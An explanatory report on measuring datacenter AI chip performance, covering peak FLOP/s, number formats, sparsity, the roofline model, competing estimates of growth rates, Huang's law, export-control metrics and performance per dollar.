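# Measuring progress in datacenter AI chips and forecasting available compute

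## How the speed of an AI chip is counted

An AI accelerator is a chip specialised for large numbers of parallel arithmetic operations. The best-known kinds are Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs), Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) and Amazon's Trainium chips. Companies and laboratories install them by the thousand in data centers, where they train AI models, run the finished models to produce output (which engineers call inference) and carry out much of the world's scientific simulation. GPUs began as hardware for drawing computer graphics, a job that also consists of repeating one small calculation on many numbers at once. By June 2025 all five of the world's top supercomputers had them, as Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) note in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*

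People in the field call the arithmetic that AI chips do "compute". Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), an overview by a research group that tracks computing trends, ranks these chips as the most important physical input to training and running AI systems. Several governments now base export controls or rules for large models on amounts of compute. But compute is easy to miscount. Nvidia lists speeds from 34 trillion to 3,958 trillion operations a second for the H100, a chip it announced in 2022, and the chip can reach only about 3 trillion on one very common task. The H100 was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024, and it is still the usual unit of comparison, although faster chips have since come out.

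### Multiplying and adding

Most of the work in a neural network is matrix multiplication. Each layer holds a table of numbers, called weights, and receives lists of numbers as input. To get one output number, the chip multiplies every number in an input list by the matching weight and adds up the products. In each step, a circuit called a multiply-accumulate unit multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. Multiplying an input matrix with B rows and D columns by a weight matrix with D rows and F columns takes B × D × F such steps, or 2BDF operations, since the multiplication and the addition count separately.

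An H100 groups its arithmetic units into 132 blocks. Each block has 128 ordinary units for 32-bit numbers and four tensor cores, which multiply small matrices directly. Each of Nvidia's first tensor cores, from 2017, multiplied two 4-by-4 matrices and added a third, performing 64 multiply-accumulate steps per clock cycle. Later generations take larger matrices. Google's TPUs multiply matrices with a systolic array, a large grid of multiply-accumulate units that measures 128 by 128 in most versions. The weights stay in the grid while the inputs move through it. Each unit multiplies an input by its weight, adds the product to the sum from one neighbour and passes the new sum to the next. Google has kept this design through five generations of training chips, according to *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (2026).

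Both designs exploit the fact that a chip multiplying matrices can use each number many times once it has fetched it from memory. It can do this because two square matrices of side n contain on the order of n² numbers, but multiplying them takes on the order of n³ operations, as *How to Think About TPUs*, a chapter of Google DeepMind's online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, points out.

### Amounts and speeds

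A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as an addition or a multiplication, and is the unit for an amount of computation. FLOP/s, or floating-point operations per second, is a unit of speed. Writers use both "FLOPs" and "FLOPS" for either unit, so readers often have to work out from context which one the writer means. The petaflop/s-day is a unit of amount, although its name contains a unit of speed. It equals 10¹⁵ operations per second sustained for 86,400 seconds, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP.

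*Transformative AI and Compute*, a series of essays on computing and AI, estimates that training OpenAI's language model GPT-3 took about 3.64 × 10²³ FLOP. One H100 running at its full 16-bit speed of 989 trillion FLOP/s would need nearly twelve years to do that. Chip makers count a multiply-accumulate step as two operations. The series notes that some writers do the same while others count it as one, so two correct counts of the same job can differ by a factor of two.

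### Peak performance and number formats

Peak performance is the highest speed a chip could reach by its specification, with every arithmetic unit busy. Nobody has to run anything to find it:

peak performance = number of units × operations per unit per clock cycle × clock frequency

*peak FLOPS*, a reference page on supercomputer specifications, calculates the H100's peak speed with 16-bit numbers. The chip has 528 tensor cores (four in each of 132 blocks), and each performs 512 multiply-accumulate steps, or 1,024 FLOP, per clock cycle. That gives 540,672 FLOP per cycle, or 989 trillion FLOP/s at 1.83 billion cycles per second.

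The first two factors are fixed properties of the chip, but the clock frequency involves a choice. A GPU speeds up when it is cool and has power to spare, and slows down under heavy load. Nvidia calculates peak speed with the faster "boost" clock. The H100's predecessor, the A100, has a boost clock of 1,410 megahertz and a base clock of 1,095, so using the base clock instead lowers its peak by more than a fifth. Supercomputer builders have used both clocks. HPE/Cray used to enter the base clock when it reported Linpack benchmark results, which made the theoretical peak look lower and the machine's efficiency look higher.

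Peak performance also depends on how many bits the chip uses for each number. A floating-point number works like scientific notation in binary: one bit holds the sign, some bits hold the exponent, which sets the scale, and the rest hold the digits. FP64 uses 64 bits and suits simulations in which small errors would build up. FP32 uses 32 bits and FP16 uses 16. BF16 also uses 16 bits, but has more range and fewer digits than FP16. With eight bits, the trade-off between range and digits becomes severe, and the H100 offers two versions of FP8, one with four exponent bits and three for digits, the other with five and two. Calculating with fewer bits takes smaller circuits and less memory traffic, so as a rule of thumb, halving the bits doubles the speed.

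The rule has exceptions. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that Nvidia's B300, a chip of 2025, is about 3.1 times as fast in FP4 as in FP8. On the H100 the large jump lies higher up, between 64-bit and 32-bit work on the tensor cores, as the speeds on NVIDIA's product page show:

| Number format and type of unit | Listed speed (trillion FLOP/s) | Speed without sparsity |
|---|---|---|
| FP64, ordinary units | 34 | 34 |
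| FP64, tensor cores | 67 | 67 |
| FP32, ordinary units | 67 | 67 |
| TF32 (reduced-precision format for 32-bit data), tensor cores | 989 | about 495 |
| FP16 or BF16, tensor cores | 1,979 | 989 |
| FP8, tensor cores | 3,958 | 1,979 |

The two columns differ because of sparsity. Many weights in a trained network are close to zero, and developers can set some of them to exactly zero without much harm. If at least two in every group of four neighbouring weights are zero, the tensor cores skip them and finish in half the time. The chip does no more arithmetic per second, but Nvidia counts the skipped operations and prints the doubled figure with an asterisk. For ordinary "dense" data, the right number is half the printed one. The two are easy to confuse because some figures appear in both columns, such as 989, which is the dense speed for 16-bit numbers and the sparse speed for TF32.

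Using tensor cores affects a chip's speed about as much as the number format does. With 16-bit numbers, NVIDIA's (2022) preliminary figures for the H100 were 120 trillion FLOP/s for the ordinary units and 1,000 trillion for the tensor cores. The higher speed applies only to matrix multiplication.

No single speed describes a chip, so adding up different models requires a common unit. The usual one is the H100-equivalent, which expresses a chip's performance as a multiple of an H100's. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* database bases this multiple on peak dense 8-bit speed. By that measure, Google's seventh-generation TPU is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

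### Power and memory

Two other lines of the specification sheet matter for almost every comparison. The first is rated power, or thermal design power (TDP), which is the power that a chip's cooling is designed to handle. For the H100 it is up to 700 watts. Epoch AI treats it as roughly the most a chip can draw continuously. Del Sozzo and colleagues cite a standard textbook's estimate that it is often about two-thirds of peak draw. These can both be true if chips briefly draw more power than their cooling could handle continuously, but rated power is then only a proxy for actual consumption. It also excludes the servers, network equipment and cooling around the chips, which bring the total draw of an AI data center to about twice the rated power of its chips, by Epoch AI's estimate.

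The second is memory bandwidth, the number of bytes per second that can move between the chip and its attached memory. The H100 has 80 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, stacked next to the processor, with a bandwidth of 3.35 terabytes (3.35 trillion bytes) per second. For many tasks, this bandwidth limits the chip's speed.

### The roofline model

A chip can only multiply numbers that have reached its arithmetic units, so a task takes time for moving data as well as for arithmetic. The arithmetic time is the task's FLOP divided by the chip's peak performance, and the data-movement time is the bytes moved divided by memory bandwidth. A well-written program does both at once, so the task takes at least as long as the longer of the two times. With no overlap, it would take their sum, which is at most double the longer time.

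Dividing the work by the time gives the roofline model, which *GQLA* (2026), a paper on faster text generation, credits to Williams and colleagues (2009):

attainable speed = the smaller of (peak performance) and (memory bandwidth × operations per byte)

A task's arithmetic intensity is the number of operations (FLOP) it performs for each byte it moves. The attainable speed rises in proportion to intensity until it reaches the chip's peak performance. This limit is reached at an intensity equal to peak performance divided by memory bandwidth. For an H100 with dense 16-bit numbers, that is 989 trillion operations per second divided by 3.35 trillion bytes per second, or about 295 operations per byte. A task with lower intensity leaves arithmetic units idle, however well the program is written.

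How To Scale Your Model's *All About Rooflines* derives the intensity of a matrix multiplication. Multiplying B input rows by a D by F weight matrix takes 2BDF operations. With 16-bit numbers, which take two bytes each, the chip moves 2BD + 2DF + 2BF bytes to read the inputs and weights and write the outputs. If B is much smaller than D and F, most of the traffic is weights, and the intensity is roughly B operations per byte. The H100 therefore needs about 300 rows at a time to reach its peak speed. In a language model, each row belongs to one token, which is a word or a piece of a word. Training processes thousands of tokens together on each chip. With 16,384 tokens and an 8,192 by 8,192 weight matrix, the full formula gives about 3,300 operations per byte, eleven times what the H100 requires.

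A language model writes text one token at a time, because each token depends on those before it. To serve one user, the chip must read every weight from memory for each token, and it uses each two-byte weight for only one multiplication and one addition. The intensity is therefore about one operation per byte, which limits the chip to 3.35 trillion FLOP/s, about a third of one percent of its peak.

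A model with 8 billion weights in a 16-bit format fills 16 gigabytes. For each token, an H100 takes 4.8 milliseconds to read the weights and 16 microseconds to do the arithmetic, about 300 times less. It can therefore produce at most about 210 tokens a second for one user, and a chip with ten times the peak performance but the same bandwidth would be no faster. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) compares real systems with this minimum time. It also counts the bytes of the key-value cache, the data the model stores about the conversation so far, which grows with the length of the text.

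Operators get around the problem by batching. If 32 users are waiting, the chip can read each weight once and use it for all of them, which raises the intensity to about 32 operations per byte and the ceiling to about 11% of peak. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) says this is why services that aim for high total output batch so aggressively. Batching doesn't help with each user's stored notes, which are different and have to be read separately. In the standard design, that part of the work stays near one operation per byte however many users there are. Reading a prompt is much easier than writing a reply because the whole text is available at the start, so the model can process all the tokens together, at an intensity near or above the corner of the roofline.

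The ranking of two chips can therefore depend on the task. *GQLA* compares the H800 and the H20-3e, which Nvidia made for the Chinese market under American export rules. The H20-3e has about a seventh of the H800's peak performance but more memory bandwidth, and it needs only about 31 operations per byte to reach its peak, against 295 for the H800. Its maximum speed is much lower than the H800's in training but higher when generating text for a single user.

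The roofline is an upper limit, and real programs fall short of it. According to *How To Scale Your Model*, H100s usually reach only 80–85% of their stated peak even when arithmetic is the bottleneck. The gap can be much wider on small jobs. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) timed the matrix multiplications of text generation in 32-bit arithmetic on an H100 and on the cheaper L40S, which has less than half the bandwidth. According to the roofline, the H100 should be faster, but the L40S matched or beat it on four of five multiplications because they were too small to occupy all of the H100. The H100 was faster on the fifth, whose output was 128,256 numbers wide.

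The bandwidth of the links between chips limits speed in the same way that memory bandwidth does. These links are far slower than memory, so a job spread over many chips needs far more arithmetic per byte exchanged. H100-equivalents account for neither limit. Epoch AI's *AI chips* page now lists an Inference Performance Index, published in November 2026, which compares chips by memory and communication as well as by FLOP/s.

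### Growth rates and doubling times

Chip speeds, prices and sales have tended to grow by a roughly constant percentage a year, and some authors report that percentage while others report a doubling time, the time a steadily growing quantity takes to double. If g is the yearly growth as a fraction, then

doubling time in years = ln 2 / ln(1 + g)

where ln is the natural logarithm. Del Sozzo and colleagues, for instance, found that the 16-bit speed of the best Nvidia chip of each year grew by 68.7% a year. The natural logarithm of 2 is 0.693 and that of 1.687 is 0.523, so the speed doubled about every 1.3 years. When a source reports that something grew "2.5 times" in a year, g is 1.5 and not 2.5, and the doubling time is about nine months.

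### From chips to usable compute

Peak performance is one of five quantities that decide how much computation a training run or a simulation gets:

usable compute = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × time × share assigned to the task

Utilisation is the fraction of peak speed that the chips deliver over the whole job. In AI training, the usual measure is model FLOP utilisation (MFU), which counts only the arithmetic that the model's training mathematically requires. The calculation also includes the share of chips assigned to the job, because owners divide their chips among many uses. Suppose a company has 20,000 H100s and gives half of them to one training run for 90 days, at a utilisation of 40%. The run therefore uses 20,000 × 0.5 × 989 trillion FLOP per second × 0.4 × 7.776 million seconds, or about 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

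The European Commission (2025) also includes a hardware-based approach to estimating training compute in the annex to its guidelines on general-purpose AI models. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele et al., 2025) describes this approach alongside a parameter-based method, which starts from the model's size and so provides a check that does not depend on the chips.

Each term has its own kind of evidence:

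| Term | Where the evidence comes from |
|---|---|
| Number of chips | Sales records, company disclosures, observed data centers |
| Peak speed | Specification sheets |
| Utilisation | Reports of real runs, standard benchmarks |
| Time | Reports of how long runs lasted |
| Share assigned to the task | Estimates of how much compute developers use, as distinct from what they own |

Peak speed is the best documented of the five. Epoch AI has compiled the specifications of more than 180 accelerators, mostly from manufacturers' datasheets. The share is harder to determine, because outsiders can't tell how a company uses its chips from how many it owns. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* partly fills that gap by estimating how much compute the largest AI developers use for research, training and inference. Forecasts also need evidence about prices and electricity supply,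 which limit how many chips anyone can run, and about physics, which limits how fast a future chip can be.

Because the terms are multiplied, an error in one changes the result by the same factor. Mistakenly using the H100's sparse speed doubles the estimate for the whole run. Peak speed and utilisation also have to refer to the same number format. A run that reaches 40% of the H100's 16-bit peak reaches only 20% of its 8-bit peak, so combining the 40% with the 8-bit speed would also double the estimate.

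## Trends in peak speed from specification sheets

Published estimates of how fast chips' peak speed has grown range from about 20% to 138% a year, although nearly all of them start from the same public specification sheets. The estimates differ in which chips they include and in how they account for two changes in chip design: the arrival of tensor cores and the move to number formats with fewer bits.

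### Fitting a line to 102 Nvidia chips

Del Sozzo and colleagues at MIT collected specifications for 102 Nvidia datacenter GPUs, from the C870 (2007) to the B300 (2025). They left out gaming and workstation cards because Nvidia varies those to suit graphics customers, and because new computing features are more likely to appear in expensive chips. They took the list of chips from two online databases, TechPowerUp and VideoCardz, and the figures from Nvidia's own documents wherever those gave them.

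For each quantity Y, such as 16-bit speed, they fitted an exponential curve:

Y = α × e^(βt)

Here t is the year, α sets the level and β sets the rate of growth. Taking logarithms turns the curve into a straight line, ln Y = ln α + βt, which ordinary least-squares regression can fit. Yearly growth is e^β − 1. For 16-bit speed, β is about 0.48, so speed grows 62.3% a year and doubles every 1.43 years.

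That result depends on what counts as a chip's 16-bit speed. Nvidia's datacenter GPUs had no 16-bit hardware before 2016 and could only emulate 16-bit arithmetic in software, so Del Sozzo and colleagues used the 32-bit speed for those chips. For chips from 2017 on, they used the speed of the tensor cores. The 32-bit series also switches to tensor-core speeds in 2020, when tensor cores began to accept 32-bit data in the TF32 format. All the main results use dense speeds. Counting sparsity would raise growth by about ten percentage points in both formats.

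| Quantity | All 102 chips | Best chip of each year |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit speed | 62.3% a year, doubling in 1.43 years | 68.7%, 1.32 years |
| 32-bit speed | 51.4%, 1.67 years | 57.8%, 1.52 years |
| Memory size | 23.4%, 3.29 years | 29.8%, 2.66 years |
| Memory bandwidth | 22.6%, 3.41 years | 29.6%, 2.68 years |

The right-hand column comes from a separate analysis of 18 chips. For each year, the group took the GPU with the highest average of 16-, 32- and 64-bit speed, provided they could find a published price for it. The best chips improved faster than the whole range because the range also includes modest cards. For instance, the L4 from 2023 has tensor cores about as fast as those of the V100 from 2017. Growth of 68.7% a year is slightly below that of Intel's desktop processors in the late 1990s, when ordinary processors were improving faster than at any other time.

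Memory bandwidth grew far more slowly than arithmetic speed. In the roofline model, the C870 needed about 4.5 operations per byte to reach its peak speed, and the H100 needs 295. The gap has not widened steadily, though. The Blackwell generation, which followed the H100's, has a dense 16-bit speed of up to 2,250 trillion FLOP/s and a bandwidth of up to 7.7 terabytes per second, or 292 operations per byte, nearly the same as the H100. Bandwidth also jumped in 2016, when Nvidia adopted high-bandwidth memory. The fastest chip of the previous generation moved 333 gigabytes per second, and the first chips with the new memory moved 732.

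The paper gives 90% confidence intervals for its growth rates. A rough calculation from the number of chips and the closeness of the fit puts the interval for 16-bit speed at about 58% to 66% a year. Small changes in the data also have little effect on the estimate. An earlier version of the paper, with 101 chips, had doubling times of 1.44 and 1.69 years for the two formats. But the intervals measure only how far chips scatter around the fitted line, taking the paper's analytical choices as given. They are probably too narrow even for that, because the regression treats each chip as independent when many are variants of one design, such as the five versions of the 2012 K20.

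### Why Epoch AI's rate is lower

Rahman estimates that 16-bit speed grows 36% a year in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, a page in Epoch AI's hardware data. Over five years, chips become about 11 times as fast at 62.3% annual growth and 4.7 times as fast at 36%. Over ten years, the figures are 127 and 22. The choice of rate therefore changes a forecast of usable compute by a factor of 2.4 after five years and nearly six after ten.

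Part of the difference may come from the choice of chips. The list behind the 36% figure includes accelerators from Google, Amazon, Huawei and many smaller makers, as well as gaming cards such as Nvidia's GeForce RTX 4070. Epoch AI includes a chip if someone used it to train a notable model, if large cloud companies rent it out for machine learning, or if its maker clearly built it for that purpose. Each chip model counts once, however many units exist, so the MTT S4000 counts as much as Nvidia's H100. The Chinese company Moore Threads released the MTT S4000 in December 2023 with a 16-bit matrix speed of about 100 trillion FLOP/s, less than Nvidia's V100 had six years earlier.

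Del Sozzo and colleagues object that this gives rarely used devices too much weight, and they include only the chips that most AI developers buy. The objection is fair, but their regression has a milder form of the same problem. It gives the H20, which Nvidia made slow enough to sell in China under export rules, the same weight as the H100. Weighting each chip by the number sold would be better. Epoch AI does this in its series on performance per dollar, but that series only begins in 2023 because earlier sales records are too sparse.

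The other cause is the treatment of tensor cores. Epoch AI fits one trend to the ordinary units and tracks tensor speeds separately, as it has since *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023). That study covered 47 accelerators from 2010 to 2023 and found that 32-bit speed on ordinary units doubled every 2.3 years, with a 90% interval of 2.1 to 2.6. A larger set of 1,948 GPUs of all kinds was slower on average but had the same doubling time. Memory size and bandwidth doubled about every four years.

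The study then measured the move to tensor cores as a one-time jump in speed. On chips with tensor cores, 16-bit tensor speed averaged about eight times the same chip's ordinary 32-bit speed, and on the H100 it was fifteen times. An eightfold gain would take seven years at the usual pace. Epoch AI did not try to fit a trend to 16-bit tensor speed because the series had only eight chips.

Del Sozzo and colleagues think this separation is a mistake. Tensor cores and ordinary units share limited space on the same chip, and Nvidia has been shrinking some kinds of unit to make room for others. A trend based only on the ordinary units therefore leaves out much of what Nvidia did with the extra transistors.

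Neither side has worked out how much of the gap each cause explains. Looking only at Nvidia's flagship chips removes the question of selection, and comparing their 16-bit speeds in three ways then gives a rough idea. The B300's speed below comes from Del Sozzo and colleagues' data, and the rest come from Epoch AI's list.

| 16-bit speed of | First chip (trillion FLOP/s) | Last chip (trillion FLOP/s) | Growth per year |
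|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary units only | P100, 2016: 21 | H100, 2022: 130 | 33% |
| Tensor cores only | V100, 2017: 120 | B300, 2025: 2,250 | 43% |
| Whichever is faster | P100, 2016: 21 | B300, 2025: 2,250 | 65% |

Each row compares only two chips, so the percentages are approximate, but the ordinary units of Nvidia's best chips improved no faster than the chips on Epoch AI's full mixed list. The growth rate reaches 65% only when the earlier chip is measured on its ordinary units and the later one on its tensor cores. Most of the disagreement therefore seems to come from pooling the two kinds of unit, and little from the choice of chips.

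AMD's chips show the same pattern. In Del Sozzo and colleagues' comparison of makers, Nvidia's best chip of 2017 was 5.1 times as fast as AMD's in 16-bit work, but by 2025 AMD's was 1.12 times as fast as Nvidia's. AMD's speed must have grown by close to 80% a year over those eight years, while Nvidia's grew by about 43%. AMD's rate was higher mainly because it only added matrix units in 2020, whereas Nvidia already had them in 2017.

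Epoch AI's separation is also imperfect. For a few recent chips, including Nvidia's B200 and AMD's MI300X, Epoch AI lists the same speed in the ordinary 16-bit column as in the tensor column, which probably raises the 36% figure a little. The figure has also changed with each revision. When Epoch AI introduced the database, with just over 100 accelerators, it estimated that raw operations per second grew around 20% a year. A later version gave 32%. After five years, growth of 36% a year produces almost twice the speed that growth of 20% does.

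Another estimate is based on the chips that the largest computer owners installed. BOND's *Trends in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a slide deck from an investment firm, reproduces Epoch AI's finding that 16-bit speed per chip in leading AI supercomputers grew 1.6-fold a year between 2019 and 2025. That is close to Del Sozzo and colleagues' rate. However, speed per chip in supercomputers can also rise because owners replace old chips sooner, which is little evidence of progress in the chips themselves.

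The pooled rate better describes what AI developers gained between 2007 and 2025, since they moved their work to tensor cores. For a forecast, the tensor-only rate is safer, because developers can make that switch only once. At 43% a year, chips become six times as fast in five years.

### Huang's law

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has claimed much faster growth. At the Computex trade show in June 2024, he said that AI compute had grown 1,000-fold in eight years. According to IoT World Today, he was comparing 19 trillion FLOP/s on a 2016 Pascal chip with 20,000 trillion on the new Blackwell chips. That is growth of 138% a year, or a doubling every ten months.

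People call this kind of claim "Huang's law". The Chip Letter's *There's a new law going on* traces it to a 2018 speech in which Huang compared a 25-fold speedup of molecular simulations over five years with the tenfold gain he credited to Moore's law. (Moore's law usually means that the number of transistors on a chip doubles every two years, which is less than a sixfold gain in five years.) A reporter at *IEEE Spectrum* named the law. It originally described the running time of a scientific program, but by 2020 the *Wall Street Journal* was applying it to AI calculations, for which Nvidia claimed a 317-fold gain since 2012.

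The 2024 version compares 19 trillion 16-bit operations per second with 20,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second with sparsity. The Next Platform's *Nvidia Unfolds GPU, Interconnect Roadmaps Out To 2027* (2024) calculates the exact ratio as 1,053 and divides it by four to adjust for the change of format, which leaves 263. That figure still includes a doubling from sparsity, without which the gain is about 130-fold, or 84% a year.

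Blackwell GPUs also have two dies, or separate pieces of silicon, joined into one processor by a very fast link. The Pascal chip had one die, so the gain per die is about 66-fold.

The second die matters even more in recent comparisons. The B300 is 2.3 times as fast as the H100 in dense 16-bit work, but each of its two dies is only about 14% faster than the H100's single die. Whether to count the second die as progress depends on the purpose. It helps someone who wants the fastest possible GPU or less data exchange between GPUs, but it does much less for speed per dollar or per watt, because the extra silicon has to be paid for and powered. The name "GPU" doesn't settle the question, because Nvidia has applied it to the whole two-die package in Blackwell and at times to a single die in the following generation, Rubin.

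The two endpoints also have smaller problems. Nineteen trillion is the speed of the plug-in card version of Pascal's P100, but the version for dense servers reached 21 trillion. The Blackwell figure converts to 2,500 trillion at dense 16-bit speed, which Epoch AI lists for the GB200, the fastest Blackwell product of 2024. The standard B200 reaches about 2,200 trillion. Comparing the faster P100 with the standard B200 reduces the gain to about 105-fold, or just over 50-fold per die.

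Four-bit weights still speed up text generation, which depends on memory bandwidth, because they need only a quarter as much memory traffic as 16-bit weights. Bandwidth rose about 11-fold, from about 0.7 terabytes per second on the P100 to about 8 on Blackwell. Generating text for a single user could therefore become at most about 11 times as fast with 16-bit weights and about 44 times as fast with 4-bit weights, both far below 1,000 times.

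In a talk, Nvidia's chief scientist, Bill Dally, broke down an earlier 1,000-fold gain in AI inference on a single GPU over roughly the decade to 2023. Merritt summarises the talk in *Heeding Huang's Law*, a post on the company's blog. Dally attributed a factor of 16 to simpler number formats, 12.5 to complex instructions, 2.5 to better manufacturing and 2 to sparsity, which multiply to 1,000. A complex instruction makes the chip do a lot of arithmetic at once, above all the matrix multiplications that tensor cores carry out. This saves energy and time because the chip fetches and decodes fewer instructions for the same work.

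Because the factors multiply, a fair comparison uses their logarithms. On that scale, number formats contributed 40% of the gain, complex instructions 37%, manufacturing 13% and sparsity 10%. Only the manufacturing share comes from the steady shrinking of transistors that most people have in mind when they extend a trend in computing.

Critics have doubted from the start that Huang's law can last. Joel Hruska argued in *ExtremeTech* in 2020 that it could not exist apart from Moore's law, that a few years of data could not establish it, and that chip makers were making the easiest improvements first. The Chip Letter argues that the first objection has turned out mostly wrong, since so little of the gain came from manufacturing, and that eleven years of improvement have answered the second. It accepts the third and suggests a weaker law, in which AI chips improve faster than Moore's law but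 by less and less. Dally was more hopeful and expected further gains from number formats, sparsity and better memory circuits. How much further the formats can shrink depends on physics and on what AI models tolerate.

### Three ways to pool number formats

The argument about Huang's law arises because new chips support number formats that old chips lack. Any long series therefore needs a rule for comparing speeds across formats. Del Sozzo and colleagues keep to a single format throughout, while Nvidia takes whichever format is fastest on each chip. A compromise is to weight each operation by the number of bits it handles.

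American export controls use a weighted measure called Total Processing Performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × MAC TOPS × bits

MAC TOPS stands for trillions of multiply-accumulate steps per second. Each step counts as two operations, so TPP for floating-point work is the speed in trillions of FLOP/s times the number of bits. If a chip supports several formats, its TPP is the highest result among them, excluding speedups from sparsity. The H100 performs 989 trillion dense 16-bit operations per second, which gives 989 × 16 = 15,824. At 8 bits it performs 1,979 trillion, which gives 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. The results are nearly equal because the H100's speed doubles when the number of bits halves. The export rules of October 2022 covered chips with a TPP of at least 4,800 and fast links to other chips. The A100's TPP is about 5,000, just above the threshold.

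Applied to the P100 and the B300, the three rules give very different rates of progress:

| Rule | P100 (2016) | B300 (2025) | Gain | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed format (FP16) | 21 | 2,250 | 107-fold | 65% |
| Lowest format available | 21 (FP16) | 14,000 (FP4) | 667-fold | 100% |
| Weighted by bits (TPP) | 336 | 56,000 | 167-fold | 73% |

The first two rows are in trillions of dense FLOP/s. The weighted rule matches the fixed format for the H100 but gives a higher result for the B300, because the B300 gains more than usual from 4-bit numbers. With 8-bit or 16-bit numbers, the B300's TPP would be 36,000.

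That difference also affects estimates of how far export rules would hold back the countries they apply to. Del Sozzo and colleagues compared the B300 with the best chip that Nvidia could sell to those countries. When that chip was the H20, the B300 had 23.6 times its TPP. After the United States agreed in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell the H200, which has the same arithmetic speed as the H100, the ratio fell to 3.54. Both ratios use the B300's 4-bit speed. For a developer who trains in 8-bit or 16-bit formats, the B300 is only about 2.3 times as fast as the H200 and about 15 times as fast as the H20.

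The number of H100-equivalents in a chip also depends on the measure used. One B300 equals 2.3 H100s by 8-bit speed, which Epoch AI uses in its sales data, but 3.5 by TPP. Epoch AI used TPP in its work on performance per dollar and found that the GB300, which is closely related to the B300, delivers roughly 200 times the performance of the P100.

Each rule has a weakness. A single format keeps the arithmetic comparable, but developers may stop using it, and the chip maker may then neglect it. This has already happened with 64-bit arithmetic, where the B300 is slower than older chips. Using the lowest-precision format counts a 4-bit multiplication as equal to a 16-bit one, although it is much less precise and many tasks cannot use it. TPP gives the 4-bit operation less weight, but its weights are a convention. Nobody has shown that a 4-bit operation is worth exactly a quarter of a 16-bit one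 to an AI developer, and its value surely differs between training and inference. For trends over many years, a fixed format is the most transparent choice, as long as the reader knows that work that can move to fewer bits has sped up more than the trend shows.

### What specification sheets leave out

Nvidia's peak speeds assume a boost clock that a chip cannot hold for long under full load. This would not affect the growth rate if every chip fell short of its listed speed by the same percentage, but the trend would be wrong if the shortfall changed from one generation to the next. Specification sheets don't show whether the shortfall has changed. The definition of the clock also differs between generations, because the H100's generation has a separate boost clock for most tensor-core work.

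Some of the entries are also inferred. Nvidia used to publish detailed descriptions of each design, but for its latest generations it has published less, and mostly about AI performance. Del Sozzo and colleagues had to derive the speeds of the B100, B200 and B300 from those of multi-GPU server platforms. They list the B300 at 2,250 trillion 16-bit FLOP/s, while Epoch AI lists it at about 2,500. An 11% difference at one end of an 18-year series changes the growth rate by less than a percentage point, but it would matter a lot to anyone judging from the last two or three chips whether progress is slowing.

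A product's listed speed reflects business decisions as well as technology. The full design behind the H100 has 18,432 ordinary 32-bit units. Nvidia sells it with 16,896 or 14,592 of them switched on, depending on the version, partly because large chips nearly always contain some defective units. The two versions share a design but differ by 16% in the number of active units, and the regression counts them as separate chips.

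Peak speed can also understate progress. In November 2026, Epoch AI used the index that accounts for memory and communication between chips to estimate that total capacity for agentic inference, in which AI models carry out long tasks by themselves, had grown 4.6-fold in a year. Capacity measured by 8-bit speed had grown only 2.6-fold. Both figures cover all the chips sold, so they include growth in the number of chips as well as their quality, but the difference between them comes from features that a trend in FLOP/s doesn't measure.

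The most serious risk is mistaking a few large jumps for steady growth. A straight line can fit the logarithm of speed very well even when the growth came in jumps, if the jumps are spread out evenly. For the best chip of each year, such a line accounts for 98% of the variation in the logarithm of 16-bit speed, but a good part of the rise came from changes that a designer can make only once. From the C870 to the B300, 16-bit speed grew about 6,400-fold in 18 years, or 63% a year. Hardware for 16-bit numbers doubled it in 2016, and the first tensor cores multiplied it by about four in 2017. Without those two steps, the gain would be about 800-fold, or 45% a year. Without the second die as well, it would be about 400-fold, or 40% a year.

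Growth of 40 percent a year is a doubling every two years, the pace of Moore's law. This figure is calculated from only two chips, and designers may well find new steps to replace the old ones, as they have several times since 2016. Del Sozzo and colleagues still doubt that the rates they measured will continue, because so many of the gains came from short-term solutions such as lower precision and multi-die GPUs.

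## Performance per dollar and per watt

Forecasters often start from a budget or from the electricity supply of a planned site. To estimate the computation available, they multiply the budget by peak speed per dollar, or the electricity supply by peak speed per watt. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes price-performance (peak speed per dollar of chip price) as the function that converts dollars into operations.

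Performance per dollar and per watt have grown more slowly than performance, because faster chips have also cost more and drawn more power. At 16-bit precision, the H100 of 2022 is about 47 times as fast as the P100 of 2016. But Epoch AI puts the H100's release price at $34,000, against $5,700 for the P100, and its rated power is 700 watts, up from 300. The H100 therefore delivers about 8 times the performance per dollar and 20 times the performance per watt.

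### Estimates of performance per dollar

In 2022, Epoch AI merged two existing price lists into a sample of 470 GPUs from Nvidia, AMD and Intel, released between 2006 and 2021. Their 32-bit speed per dollar doubled every 2.46 years (95% interval 2.24 to 2.72), or 33% growth a year. Earlier estimates of the doubling time for GPUs had ranged from 1.5 to 4.4 years. Among the 26 GPUs that researchers had used for milestone AI models, speed per dollar doubled every 2.07 years, but with so few chips the interval was wider (1.54 to 3.13). Epoch AI suspected that part of this faster growth came from AI labs buying better cards over time, and considered 2.5 years the more reliable figure.

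Other authors report how fast the price of a given speed falls. If that price falls by a fraction d each year, performance per dollar grows by 1/(1 − d) − 1. Martin Baily and colleagues, whose work Del Sozzo and colleagues summarise, found that the price per trillion FLOP/s fell about 24% a year, so performance per dollar grew about 32% a year. Baily and colleagues also reported that speed grew 23% a year while prices fell 1%, which would raise performance per dollar by only 24% a year, so the 32% may be somewhat too high.

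Del Sozzo and colleagues' own rate for 32-bit speed is 31.3% a year, close to both of these, although they found much faster growth in speed:

| 32-bit estimate | Chips | Speed | Price | Speed per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2022 | GPUs of all kinds | +35% a year | about +2% | +33% |
| Baily and colleagues | GPUs of all kinds | +23% | −1% | +24% to +32% |
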